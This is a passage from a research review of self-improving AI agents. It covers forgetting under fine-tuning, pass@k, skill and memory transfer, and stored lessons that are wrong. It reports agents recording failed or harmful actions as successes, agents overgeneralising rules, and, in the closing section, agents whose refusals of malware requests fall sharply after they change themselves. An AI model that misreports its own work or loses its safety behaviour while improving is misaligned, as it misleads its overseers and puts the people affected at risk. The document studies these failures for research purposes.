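Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, π(y|x) is the tuned model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. It grows when the tuned model gives very low probability to answers that the base model favoured.

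An example shows why reinforcement learning may keep this number low. Suppose the base model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning samples A five times as often as B, so it reinforces A more. If it eliminates C and keeps A and B in the same ratio, the tuned model gives A 83% of the time and B 17%. Supervised fine-tuning on a textbook that always gives B would push B to 100%. Both tuned models are always right, but the supervised one has moved much further from the base model.

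Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, reinforcement learning converges to the fully successful model closest to the starting model. The proof measures closeness by KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀). In the example, this divergence is 0.51 for the model that kept the ratio and 2.30 for the one that copied the textbook.

The researchers tested the link between divergence and forgetting on a small network that could recognise digits and clothing. They retrained it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fitted the results from both training methods, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). When they measured the divergence in the direction used in the proof, R² was 0.93.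 For the language models, R² was 0.71.

A correlation like this could have another cause, so Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the training answers directly. For the digit task, they worked out which set of fully correct labels was closest to the base model's outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched the results of reinforcement learning. The choice of answers therefore seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

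Another experiment, on the chemistry questions, compared four training methods. Two used the model's own answers and two used outside answers, and one of each pair also used wrong answers as negative examples. Models trained on their own answers stayed closer to the base model and forgot less, while negative examples made little difference. One of the two methods that used the model's own answers trained it only on the correct ones. Wu and colleagues did something similar, but their models got worse at algebra. They collected a full batch of answers before each round, so the model was learning from an older version of itself, and they repeated this over several rounds. They also tested harder problems of a related kind rather than general benchmarks. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results.

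The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in the digit task. Even when Shenfeld and colleagues weighted each change by its importance to the old task, R² was only 0.58. This gives reason to doubt the penalty that Yu and colleagues derived from the curvature argument, which relies on a similar measure.

An operator can calculate KL divergence during training without any data from old tasks, so it is a convenient warning sign. But it is a single number for the whole model and doesn't show which inputs the model now handles worse, so a router can't use it. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence damages old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

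### Rare successes that tuning can remove

Tuning can also leave a model unable to solve problems it used to solve occasionally, and scoring one answer per question can hide this loss. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model has about a 92% chance of solving the second one at least once, so its pass@128 is about 96%, compared with 50% for the tuned model.

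Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models on one attempt at problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its tuned version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also read a base model's reasoning on 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead.

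The finding offers limited support for fallback. It suggests keeping the base model for hard problems where the agent can make many attempts and check each one, for instance by running unit tests on code. If the agent has only one attempt, the same results favour the tuned model. Also, the base models used for mathematics had only been pretrained, whereas most agents start from instruction-following models.

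Later papers found cases in which reinforcement learning did add abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of puzzles that Qwen3-4B-Instruct could not solve in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in several stages, the model solved all of them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that whether training adds abilities varies by task and model size. Training widened the range of logic puzzles that models could solve, while the gains in mathematics seemed to draw mostly on what the base models could already do. The paper also warns that pass@k is sensitive to the sampling settings.

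The result may also differ for agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied the number of attempts and the number of tool-use steps allowed. The trained agent's lead over its base model grew with more attempts, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. Most of the improvement came from how the agent used the information it retrieved rather than from what it searched for. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the current consensus as a compromise in which reinforcement learning mostly makes existing successes more reliable but may teach new behaviour near the edge of what the base model can do.

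### Agents in environments they did not train in

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, made a direct comparison between base and tuned agents. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one of five environments and tested it in all five. SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine, TextCraft is a crafting game, and BabyAI has the agent move around a grid. These are the average scores over eight attempts per task:

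| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The gains were largest by far in the training environment, but scores in the other environments rose in 15 of 20 cases. The tuned models outscored the base model there by an average of 3.4 points. An operator who fell back to the base model in every unfamiliar environment would have lost that gain. Falling back only in the five cases where tuning had hurt would have raised the average gain to 5.1 points.

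Those five cases would have been hard to predict. Training in BabyAI cut the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, the largest drop in the table. BabyAI lists the valid actions at each step and WebShop does not, so the model may have learned to rely on the list. But Xi and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in BabyAI, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The shift in environment was the same for both models, so a detector that measured how much the WebShop pages differed from BabyAI could not have distinguished the model that fallback would help from the one it would harm.

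Agents had much less trouble with harder tasks in a familiar environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. They also trained agents in several environments one after another, and the agents forgot little about the earlier ones.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* found that agents transferred better after training in environments with more detailed observations and more demanding planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant content to the observations also made agents more robust in other environments.

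Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, built an agent that fits the definition of self-improvement more closely, since it learns through both its weights and its memory. After each attempt, the model estimates how much of the task it completed and writes down a lesson. It earns an extra reward if the estimate exceeds its best average success rate so far on that task, so a failed attempt that made progress can still count. In later training, half of its attempts draw on the stored lessons and half do not. The comparison below includes GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against others at the same task:

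| Task | Base model | GRPO | RetroAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 16.9% | 77.3% | 95.6% |
| WebShop | 0.8% | 66.9% | 82.3% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 2.6% | 11.2% | 38.3% |
| MineSweeper | 6.5% | 39.3% | 48.2% |

RetroAgent also did well under mild distribution shifts. In unseen ALFWorld rooms, it succeeded 92.9% of the time on the first attempt and 100% within three attempts. Its success rate fell on MineSweeper boards with more mines than it had trained on, but remained higher than that of the other trained agents. The base model is so weak at these tasks that falling back to it would almost certainly have lowered performance.

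Most of what RetroAgent learned ended up in its weights. Its WebShop success rate fell only from 82.3% to 77.1% when it had no access to its stored lessons. Deleting such an agent's memory would therefore leave most of the changes in place, good or bad.

The base scores in these studies depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 16.9% on ALFWorld in the table above and 26.6% in the study by Xi and colleagues. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also cite earlier results of 31.2% when the model is prompted to reason before each action, and 42.7% when it can also reflect on its failures. Some of the gain from tuning may therefore come from learning to work in the environment's format, and a better harness could provide part of that gain. A fair test of fallback would give the base model the best available harness.

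### Decline on familiar tasks

Most of these experiments used a single training run, and most of the models had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a repeated process in which each round builds on the results of the last. A single run can't show whether small losses accumulate over many rounds, and small models may not behave like the much larger models used in leading agents.

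In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) also used small models, but trained them repeatedly. Lin trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming problems, rewarding each correct solution and using REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In one long run, the 7B model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

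The tasks came from the same distribution throughout, so this was not an OOD failure, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have had nothing to flag. Lin's explanation is that training first strengthened useful habits, then narrowed the model's answers around brittle patterns that had happened to earn rewards. The model reached 81% after 20 more steps when training restarted from the best checkpoint, a copy saved at step 50, but ended at 0% when training restarted from step 150.

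Penalising KL divergence did not prevent the collapse. After a first "campaign" of 50 training steps, the model was at 6% without a penalty, 7% with a fixed one and 0% with one that grew between campaigns. After the third campaign, the figures were 22%, 8% and 0%. Lin argues that the penalty tied the model to the damaged version left by the previous campaign. That can't explain the collapse in the first campaign, which had no damaged version before it. The result doesn't contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who used KL divergence to predict losses on other tasks. A penalty also discourages divergence but doesn't limit it, so the model may still have diverged a lot.

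Lin then ran ten campaigns of 20 steps in a row and tested three remedies:

- **CARE (Capability-Aware Research Experience)** acts between campaigns. It compares the final success rate with the peak, records the result, and decides whether to continue as before, run a shorter trial or reject the approach.
- **Early stopping** limits each campaign to three steps beyond the point at which the previous one peaked, with a minimum of eight steps, and carries the best checkpoint forward.
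- **GRPO** replaces REINFORCE as the training method.

The success rates at the end of the tenth campaign, averaged over three to five runs, were:

| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO alone | 6.8% | 20.7% |

CARE's advantage over REINFORCE alone was statistically significant for the 3B model but not for the 7B model. One reason CARE didn't help more is that it acts only after a drop has happened. On average, 78% of the fall from peak to end under REINFORCE alone happened in a single training step, usually near the end of the campaign. GRPO didn't remove these sudden drops either, although more of each campaign's progress carried over to the next.

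Combining GRPO with early stopping improved two of three runs. The third run's success rate was 33–34% in the eighth and ninth campaigns, then fell to zero in the tenth. Rolling back to the version from the ninth campaign would have avoided that drop.

On one held-out set of Python problems, the untouched 7B base model outperformed both tuned versions. It solved 25.0%, compared with 12.3% after five campaigns of REINFORCE alone and 20.0% after five with CARE. On another held-out Python set, the model trained without CARE scored 41.5% and the one trained with it 26.8%. A gate choosing between the two tuned versions would therefore have picked a different one depending on the test set.

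## Experiments on agents that rewrite their instructions, memory and skills

An agent can also rewrite the text in its harness without changing its weights. Researchers can easily compare the result with the base agent by running the same model with and without the new text. In several experiments from 2026, the text helped less on new tasks than on the tasks it came from, and in some, the agent did worse with the text than without it.

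### Gains that shrink on new tasks

*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) compared six ways of writing skills. Five let an agent practise on training tasks and revise the skill after each round, for up to 20 rounds. The sixth wrote a skill once and never changed it. All six used the same model (Qwen3-Coder-480B), harness and tasks. The base agent was the same agent with no skill.

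The tasks came from six benchmarks, which covered editing spreadsheets, fixing bugs in real code, answering clinicians' health questions, making scientific visualisations, and writing R programs for clinical-trial data and for bioinformatics. Most benchmarks had 40 training tasks, 20 validation tasks for choosing between versions of a skill, and 17 to 40 test tasks, which were held back until every method had chosen its final skill. The two R benchmarks shared one training run, so each method's R skill counts twice in the results.

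Piao and colleagues define three quantities:

- **Training gain** is the score on the training tasks with the skill, minus the base agent's score on them.
- **Test gain** is the same difference on the test tasks.
- **Retention** is the test gain minus the training gain.

EvoSkill, one of the five methods that revise a skill, raised the score by 17.5 points on the training spreadsheets (from 42.5% to 60%) but by only 2.5 points on the test spreadsheets (from 27.5% to 30%). Retention, the test gain minus the training gain, was therefore −15 points, the lowest in the study. Comparing 60% with 30% directly would make the skill look worse than it was, because the test spreadsheets were harder and the base agent also scored 15 points lower on them.

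Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved the training score. Five of those kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Ten of the 36 did worse on the test tasks than the base agent. The scores also show how these losses relate to performance in training:

| Test score compared with the base agent | Skills that improved in training | Skills that did not |
|---|---|---|
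| Higher | 18 | 3 |
| Equal | 1 | 4 |
| Lower | 2 | 8 |

Eight of the ten harmful skills had also failed to improve the training score, so most of the harm was foreseeable. A gate that kept a skill only if it beat the base agent on the training tasks would have rejected those eight skills along with three useful ones, raising the average test gain across the 36 results from 1.6 to 2.6 points. The clearest case is the SkillOpt method's R skill, which scored 15% on the training tasks when the base agent scored 42.5%. SkillOpt tests its edits on validation tasks, but that evidently did not prevent this skill from scoring below the base agent.

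The samples are small, so one test task accounts for 2.5 to 5.9 points on most of the benchmarks. The highest retention in the study, +3.4 points, came from a skill that solved one more test task out of 17 than the base agent.

Piao and colleagues also used test tasks of the same type as the training tasks, testing spreadsheet skills on new spreadsheets and coding skills on bugs in new repositories. They did not measure how a spreadsheet skill affects an agent that has to fix code, so even these losses arose under a fairly mild distribution shift.

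Within that range, greater distance between training and test tasks did not bring larger losses. The health test questions came from medical specialties absent from training, yet every skill helped, raising the base agent's score from 23.9% to between 28.6% and 32.4%. The spreadsheet tasks involved the same kinds of operation in training and test, yet retention was poor. Piao and colleagues point out that six benchmarks are too few to settle the matter. Still, a detector that flagged the new specialties as unfamiliar and sent those questions to the base agent would have lowered the score with all six skills.

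### Rules that lose their conditions

Piao and colleagues read the final skills to find out why some carried over badly. These skills tended to turn a fix for one training task into a rule for every task. One of them prescribed particular column names and an output file as if every spreadsheet task had them. Two edits from SkillOpt's run on the R tasks had similar effects in training and opposite effects on the test tasks:

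| Edit to the skill | Change in training score | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2: add general checks of output files and of row and column counts | +2.5 | +10 |
| Round 9: replace "create summary files when required" with "always create" them | +5 | −5 |

The second edit had better training scores. The new rule does no harm on tasks that need a summary file, but the agent now creates one for every other task too.

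A careful reader might catch such an edit before the agent adopts it. Piao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol estimate from the text alone how likely an edit was to fix or break a task. It rated both of these edits as harmful. Over 45 edits, the correlation between its estimates and the real change in test score was 0.39 for spreadsheets and about zero for R programs. It did better with finished skills, where the skill it rated higher also had the higher test score in 108 of 126 pairs. However, 36 of those pairs included the researchers' own method, which scored highest on every benchmark and may have been easy to pick out.

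Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, found the same error in agents that write down lessons after failing. In WebShop, an agent has to click "Back to Search" on a results page before starting a new search. One agent skipped this step, got an error message and correctly worked out why. But it stored the lesson that it should click Back whenever it was on a results page, which would prevent it from ever opening a product. Three paid annotators reviewed the stored lessons and found that roughly 20% to 35% of updates, depending on the model, system and environment, had dropped a condition or stated something with more certainty than the evidence allowed.

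A skill can also mislead an agent when nothing in it is false. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, studied cases in which a stored skill resembles the current task but the task needs a different tool. They measured how strongly the model favoured the wrong tool just before it named one. The measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

margin = (highest logit of a wrong tool) − (highest logit of the right tool or of declining to act)

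The margin was 7.31 with no skills in the prompt and 10.71 with two skills drawn from past successes. Each extra point multiplies the odds of the wrong tool relative to the acceptable choices by about 2.7, so the two skills raised those odds about 30-fold. The margin fell to 2.26 when Lin and colleagues added "boundary" fields to each skill, which state when it applies, what signs of risk to look for, what to avoid and how to recover from an error.

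A positive margin means that the model favours the wrong tool. The margin was already positive without any skills, and the boundary fields reduced it, but it stayed positive. Part of the drop came from the longer prompt, since two control versions, which added the same amount of neutral padding or of further procedural text, had margins of 6.60 and 5.14. The margins should not be read as error rates, because the researchers selected cases where the retrieved skill did not apply.

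To test whether the model was using the boundary fields, Lin and colleagues blocked its attention to them when it chose a tool. The preference for the wrong tool rose by 3.45 in a model with 8 billion parameters but by only 0.27 in one with 14 billion.

On whole benchmarks, even the plain skills helped. AppWorld has agents carry out tasks across simulated apps, and BFCL tests whether a model calls the right functions over several turns of conversation:

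| Benchmark and model | No skills | Plain skills | Skills with boundary fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 66.1% | 76.2% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-397B | 35.1% | 53.0% | 54.8% |
| BFCL, Qwen3-32B | 43.5% | 46.8% | 46.9% |
| BFCL, Qwen3.5-397B | 52.0% | 53.4% | 53.8% |

Deleting every skill to avoid the wrong-tool problem would have done more harm than good. The problem appears in one part of BFCL, where requests leave out a needed parameter. The larger model scored 44.5% there with no skills and 40.0% with plain ones, and adding the boundary fields raised its score to 44.0%. Withholding a skill when its conditions aren't met would be a narrower fallback than removing the whole library.

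### Lessons from failure

Agents often fail at unfamiliar tasks, so it matters what they can learn from failure alone. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ten models and three systems: ReasoningBank, which stores lessons in a memory; SkillOpt, which edits a skill; and Evo-Harness, which compiles guidance for general use and for particular kinds of task. Each agent started with nothing stored and worked through tasks that the same model had already failed three times in a row. It updated itself only after failures, and nobody told it whether it had succeeded or what the right answer was.

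After each update, the researchers gave the agent another try at the tasks it had just failed. At intervals they also froze what it had learned and tested it on unseen tasks from the same environment. The agents repaired some of their failures, but most gained little on the unseen tasks. These examples come from WebShop and from WebArena, which has agents use working copies of websites:

| Model and system | Unseen tasks | Before | After |
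|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | Forum | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | Forum | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | Shop administration | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | WebShop | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | WebShop | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | WebShop | 21.6 | 32.2 |

The forum had only 27 test tasks, so the largest drop in the table is from seven solved tasks to two. The last row shows a clear gain, but it did not recur across the other models and systems. Zhao and colleagues also extended the training on ALFWorld to 800 tasks for three models, but this brought no sustained improvement either.

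On the WebArena sites, between 3.5% and 15.4% of second tries succeeded. Some of these successes may have been luck. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail it four times in a row about two thirds of the time, and it may then succeed on the fifth try without having learned anything.

Many of the lessons that agents recorded were wrong. One agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and kept looking for the lamp until it ran out of steps. It then recorded its exhaustive search as a successful strategy. Across the systems and environments that the annotators reviewed, agents credited a harmful action as a success in 20% to 44% of updates and blamed the failure on the wrong cause in 25% to 53%.

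A wrong lesson can affect later tasks. After one failed phone-support conversation, an agent stored a rule to transfer a customer to a human if three explanations had not helped. In a later conversation, it kept asking the customer to find a menu item called "run_speed_test", which the customer couldn't find because it was the name of an internal tool. The agent then applied its rule and transferred the call without trying several possible repairs.

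Zhao and colleagues removed the wrong lessons, keeping only those they had verified by hand, and tested five combinations of model, system and environment. In all five, the agents solved slightly more of the tasks they had originally failed, but on unseen tasks, four of the five did no better than the agent with no lessons. Many of the correct lessons were tied to specific steps of the task they came from.

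With Qwen3.5-27B, learning from successful attempts produced larger gains on unseen tasks than learning from failures. Adding official feedback to the failures, or letting the agent go back into the environment to investigate them, helped less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that successes helped more because they contain a complete procedure that works, while failures show what went wrong. The comparison is confounded, though, because the successes came from much easier tasks, which the model had solved three times out of three. Those tasks may also have been more like the unseen tasks that the model was close to solving.

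### Memory that keeps growing

Agents can also get worse as they accumulate lessons. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol work through 450 coding tasks in a fixed order. At each checkpoint, they tested the agents again on the first 50 tasks and on 50 tasks the agents had never seen. Agents using two existing memory systems, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores reusable routines, did better at first than the agent with no memory. As their memories grew, both fell below it on both sets of tasks, and earlier on the unseen tasks.

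After 400 tasks, Agent Workflow Memory held 270 entries and ReasoningBank held 665. The better of the two scored 62% on the early tasks and 60% on the unseen ones. Hippo, the researchers' own system, held 83 entries and scored 86% and 82%. A version of Hippo that never removed entries scored 72% and 66%, so pruning seems to account for much of its lead.

Song and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline but did not test them separately. New entries may crowd out useful older ones when the agent searches its memory, and a wrong entry does damage every time the agent retrieves it. The second problem occurred in an early version of Hippo. One task was to list the repositories with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to, and there were none. The system stored the advice to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this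 advice and answered "N/A" even though suitable repositories existed, and it failed all eight attempts at each. A later version instead stored a procedure for sorting the project list by stars and checking the counts. It solved the same three tasks on every attempt.

This kind of decline is hard to catch with a detector of unfamiliar inputs, because the agent also got worse on the first 50 tasks, which it had already worked through. Regularly comparing the agent with one that has no memory would catch the decline. Song and colleagues' results suggest repeating the comparison as the memory grows, since a test early in the run would have favoured keeping the memory.

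### Old tasks after new ones

The experiments so far mostly kept to one kind of task. Yu and colleagues, who proposed the curvature argument, changed the tasks partway through to see whether agents lose what they learned first. In each of four experiments they compared ordinary self-improvement with a version that protects whatever the earlier tasks relied on. These are the scores on the earlier tasks at the end:

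| What the agent changed | Order of tasks | Model | Ordinary | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Simple, then complex customer service | GPT-5.1 | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| | | GPT-5 nano | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| Skills (algebra score) | Algebra, geometry, number theory | GPT-5 nano | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| | | GPT-4o mini | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Weights (anatomy score) | Anatomy, biochemistry, dentistry | Qwen3-0.6B | 29.4% | 30.5% |
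| | | Llama3.2-3B | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Memory (average score) | Three areas of mathematics, then geometry | Two models | 81.6% | 83.3% |

The main result is in the first row, 41.8% against 52.8%. Both scores come from agents that started with the same workflow, built on simple tasks, and then adapted to complex ones. The comparison shows that protection helped, but not whether either agent had become worse than the starting workflow. Deciding whether to fall back requires the starting workflow's score, but the main tables for workflows, skills and weights compare only the two changed agents.

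The gap also amounts to only eight tasks. Of the 68 simple tasks across three kinds of business, the ordinary agent solved 27 and the protected one 35, in a single round of evaluation. The percentages are averages over the three kinds of business.

Yu and colleagues attribute this to the checks that the ordinary agent kept adding to its workflow. Each check prevented some error on a complex task, but together they made the agent reject valid actions that were slightly unusual. The protected agent, whose optimiser received a description of what the original workflow did well, ended up with a shorter workflow and scored higher on the complex tasks (33.4% against 23.9%). Under the curvature argument, the ordinary agent would have traded old abilities for new ones, so it should have done better on those tasks. It may instead have overfitted to the complex tasks it practised on, which were only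 a fifth of the total.

In the skills experiment, the library could hold 30 skills and discarded the least used when it was full. Geometry and number theory skills gradually displaced the earlier ones. The protected version merged similar skills before deleting any. In the weights experiment, the model repeatedly trained on its own correct answers. The protected version penalised changes to weights that mattered to earlier subjects, following elastic weight consolidation, an existing method from research on forgetting in neural networks. Yu and colleagues report that the ordinary agents' scores on the first subject declined as they moved on to later subjects. The decline is measured from an agent that had already tuned itself on the first subject, so it doesn't show that scores fell below the base agent's.

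In the memory experiment, the agent's average score on the three earlier areas fell from 83.9% before it learned geometry to 81.6% afterwards. When it scored 83.9%, it had already filled its memory with notes on those three areas. Rolling back to that version would have recovered the 2.3 points, but resetting to an empty memory might have either recovered them or lowered the score further.

### Changes that did transfer

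Some self-written changes did help on new tasks. In *EVOLVEMEM*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an agent improve how it searched its stored memories, while leaving the memories themselves largely unchanged. The agent could change, for instance, how many entries to retrieve, how to combine keyword search with search by meaning, and whether to split a question into parts. In each round, a language model read a log of wrong answers and proposed new settings. If the score then dropped by more than a set amount, the system returned to the best settings so far.

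On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, the F1 score (a measure of overlap between the given and correct answers) rose from 30.5% to 54.3% over seven rounds. Liu and colleagues report that the settings also improved performance when transferred between benchmarks. The system started from a deliberately minimal set-up, which left plenty of room for improvements that help across benchmarks. An agent that was already well tuned might have had to lose performance on one benchmark to gain on another.

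Piao and colleagues' Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO) also avoids storing the details of particular tasks. It keeps only a six-part guide on how to write skills, covering steps such as reading the task, choosing tools and checking the result. For each new task, the model uses the guide and the task's files to write a new skill, and discards that skill after the task. During training, each edit changes one part of the guide. On most of the benchmarks, the agent keeps an edit only if it fixes more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks, so an edit that breaks two tasks must fix at least five.

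GSO had the highest test score on all six benchmarks, beating the best existing method by 4.3 points (health questions) to 22.5 points (fixing code). Unlike the other methods, it also made an extra call to the model for each task at test time, checked its own output and could try once more. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results which part of the method produced the gain. Running the original, unedited guide with the same extra steps would show how much of the gain came from those steps rather than from what the agent learned.

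Its results are also evidence against a gate based only on training scores. On the visualisation tasks, GSO scored 55.7% in training, five points below the base agent, but 70.0% on the test tasks, where the base agent scored 58.3%. A gate that required an improvement in training would have rejected the most useful change on that benchmark.

Hippo does store lessons, but it bases them on more evidence. The agent attempts each task eight times with the same memory. A judge model picks out the failures and the successes that owed something to luck, and the system compares the attempts to find which decisions made the difference. It then checks the new lesson against similar ones, removes duplicates and writes down when each lesson applies. Song and colleagues tested parts of this process on WebArena with GPT-5.6 Sol:

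| How the agent built its memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Summarise each attempt separately, only add entries | 61.3% |
| Compare attempts, only add entries | 70.1% |
| Compare attempts, rewrite entries freely | 54.6% |
| Compare attempts, add and delete entries (Hippo) | 72.9% |

The agent performed slightly worse with lessons drawn from single attempts than with no memory, but lessons drawn from comparing attempts made it perform better than with no memory. When the lessons could be rewritten freely, the agent scored almost ten points lower than with no memory, even though the lessons came from the same kind of comparison. An agent that repeatedly edits its own notes may be especially likely to remove the conditions under which they were correct.

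WebArena was a favourable setting for Hippo because many of its tasks are variants of one another, and because the judge had access to each task's official result and correct answer when it helped to form lessons. One lesson, about adding members to a project, raised the number of successes on four variants of one task from zero to eight in eight attempts. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where the judge had no access to correct answers, Hippo still raised the success rate from 81.5% to 88.5%.

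Song and colleagues also argue that self-improvement should have to beat simple retrying. On four of the WebArena sites, the agent with no memory succeeded 64.3% of the time on a single attempt, but it solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Retrying only helps if something can pick out the successful attempt.

The changes that transferred were based on more than one attempt, or on a score that the agent checked before keeping the change, and they stored general procedures or settings more than the details of one task. None of these features guarantees transfer. SkillOpt tests its edits, and Zhao and colleagues found that its scores on unseen tasks fluctuated less than those of the other two systems, but it also produced the R skill that scored far below the base agent. The lessons that Zhao and colleagues verified by hand were correct but still did not transfer. The studies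 also differ in their models, tasks and feedback, so comparing them can't isolate what makes a change transfer.

Hippo also lets the agent fall back to working without memory, as the base agent would. It retrieves the five most similar lessons, and the model then selects one or none. The agent used a lesson in 3,750 of 6,064 recorded attempts on WebArena.

Song and colleagues checked these choices by treating a lesson as relevant if it came from the same template as the current task. When the memory held a relevant lesson, the agent chose one 75.2% of the time. When it held none, the agent correctly declined to use any lesson 62.0% of the time. Requiring only a minimum similarity of 0.65 raised correct refusals to 72.2% but lowered correct selections to 33.3%. Similarity alone was therefore a poor indicator of whether a lesson applied. Having the model read the candidates worked better, but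 it required an extra call for each task.

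## Safety tests before and after self-improvement

An agent should decline harmful requests, such as one to write malware, but it rarely practises on them, so they are out of distribution for its self-improvement. It can therefore get better at everything its operator measures while becoming more likely to comply with them. A fallback triggered only by falling task scores would not detect this change.

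*SEABench* (2026) gave agents the same 720 tests before and after they changed themselves. The agents completed 35.7% of the tasks before and 47.2% after, but safety failures also rose. The benchmark's stress tests are designed to find such failures, so the results don't show how common the failures are in ordinary use.

### Changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for safety losses along four routes: weights, memory, tools and workflow. Absolute Zero changes a model's weights by having it invent coding problems and learn from solving them. SE-Agent stores strategies from past bug fixes in memory, and AFlow searches for better workflows. All three did better on ordinary tasks but refused fewer requests for malware:

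| What changed | Task score | Malware requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B) | Mathematics: 54.0% → 72.6% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Memory (SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Bug fixing: 46% → 60% | 99.4% → 54.4% |
| Workflow (AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B) | Python problems: 81.6% → 93.3% | 36.3% → 5.6% |

An agent can accept a harmful request and fail to carry it out, so harm may increase by less than refusals fall. SE-Agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, while its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it carried out, rose by 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%.

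The AFlow result is surprising because the new workflow, which generated three answers and picked one, looked harmless. But the selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malware request could also be the most harmful.

Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems and solutions that Absolute Zero generated for one of its models. They also used supervised fine-tuning to train a copy of the starting model on the correct solutions. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the starting model answered safely 70.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the model trained with Absolute Zero's reinforcement learning and 52.25% for the fine-tuned copy. This matches Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to damage old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does.

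Models that start out much safer can also become less safe. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed three instruction-tuned models through 500 steps of self-training. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at the start and about 70–75% at the end, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. However, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can improve reasoning without making a model less safe. Absolute Zero also checks its answers automatically, so automatic checking alone doesn't guarantee safety.

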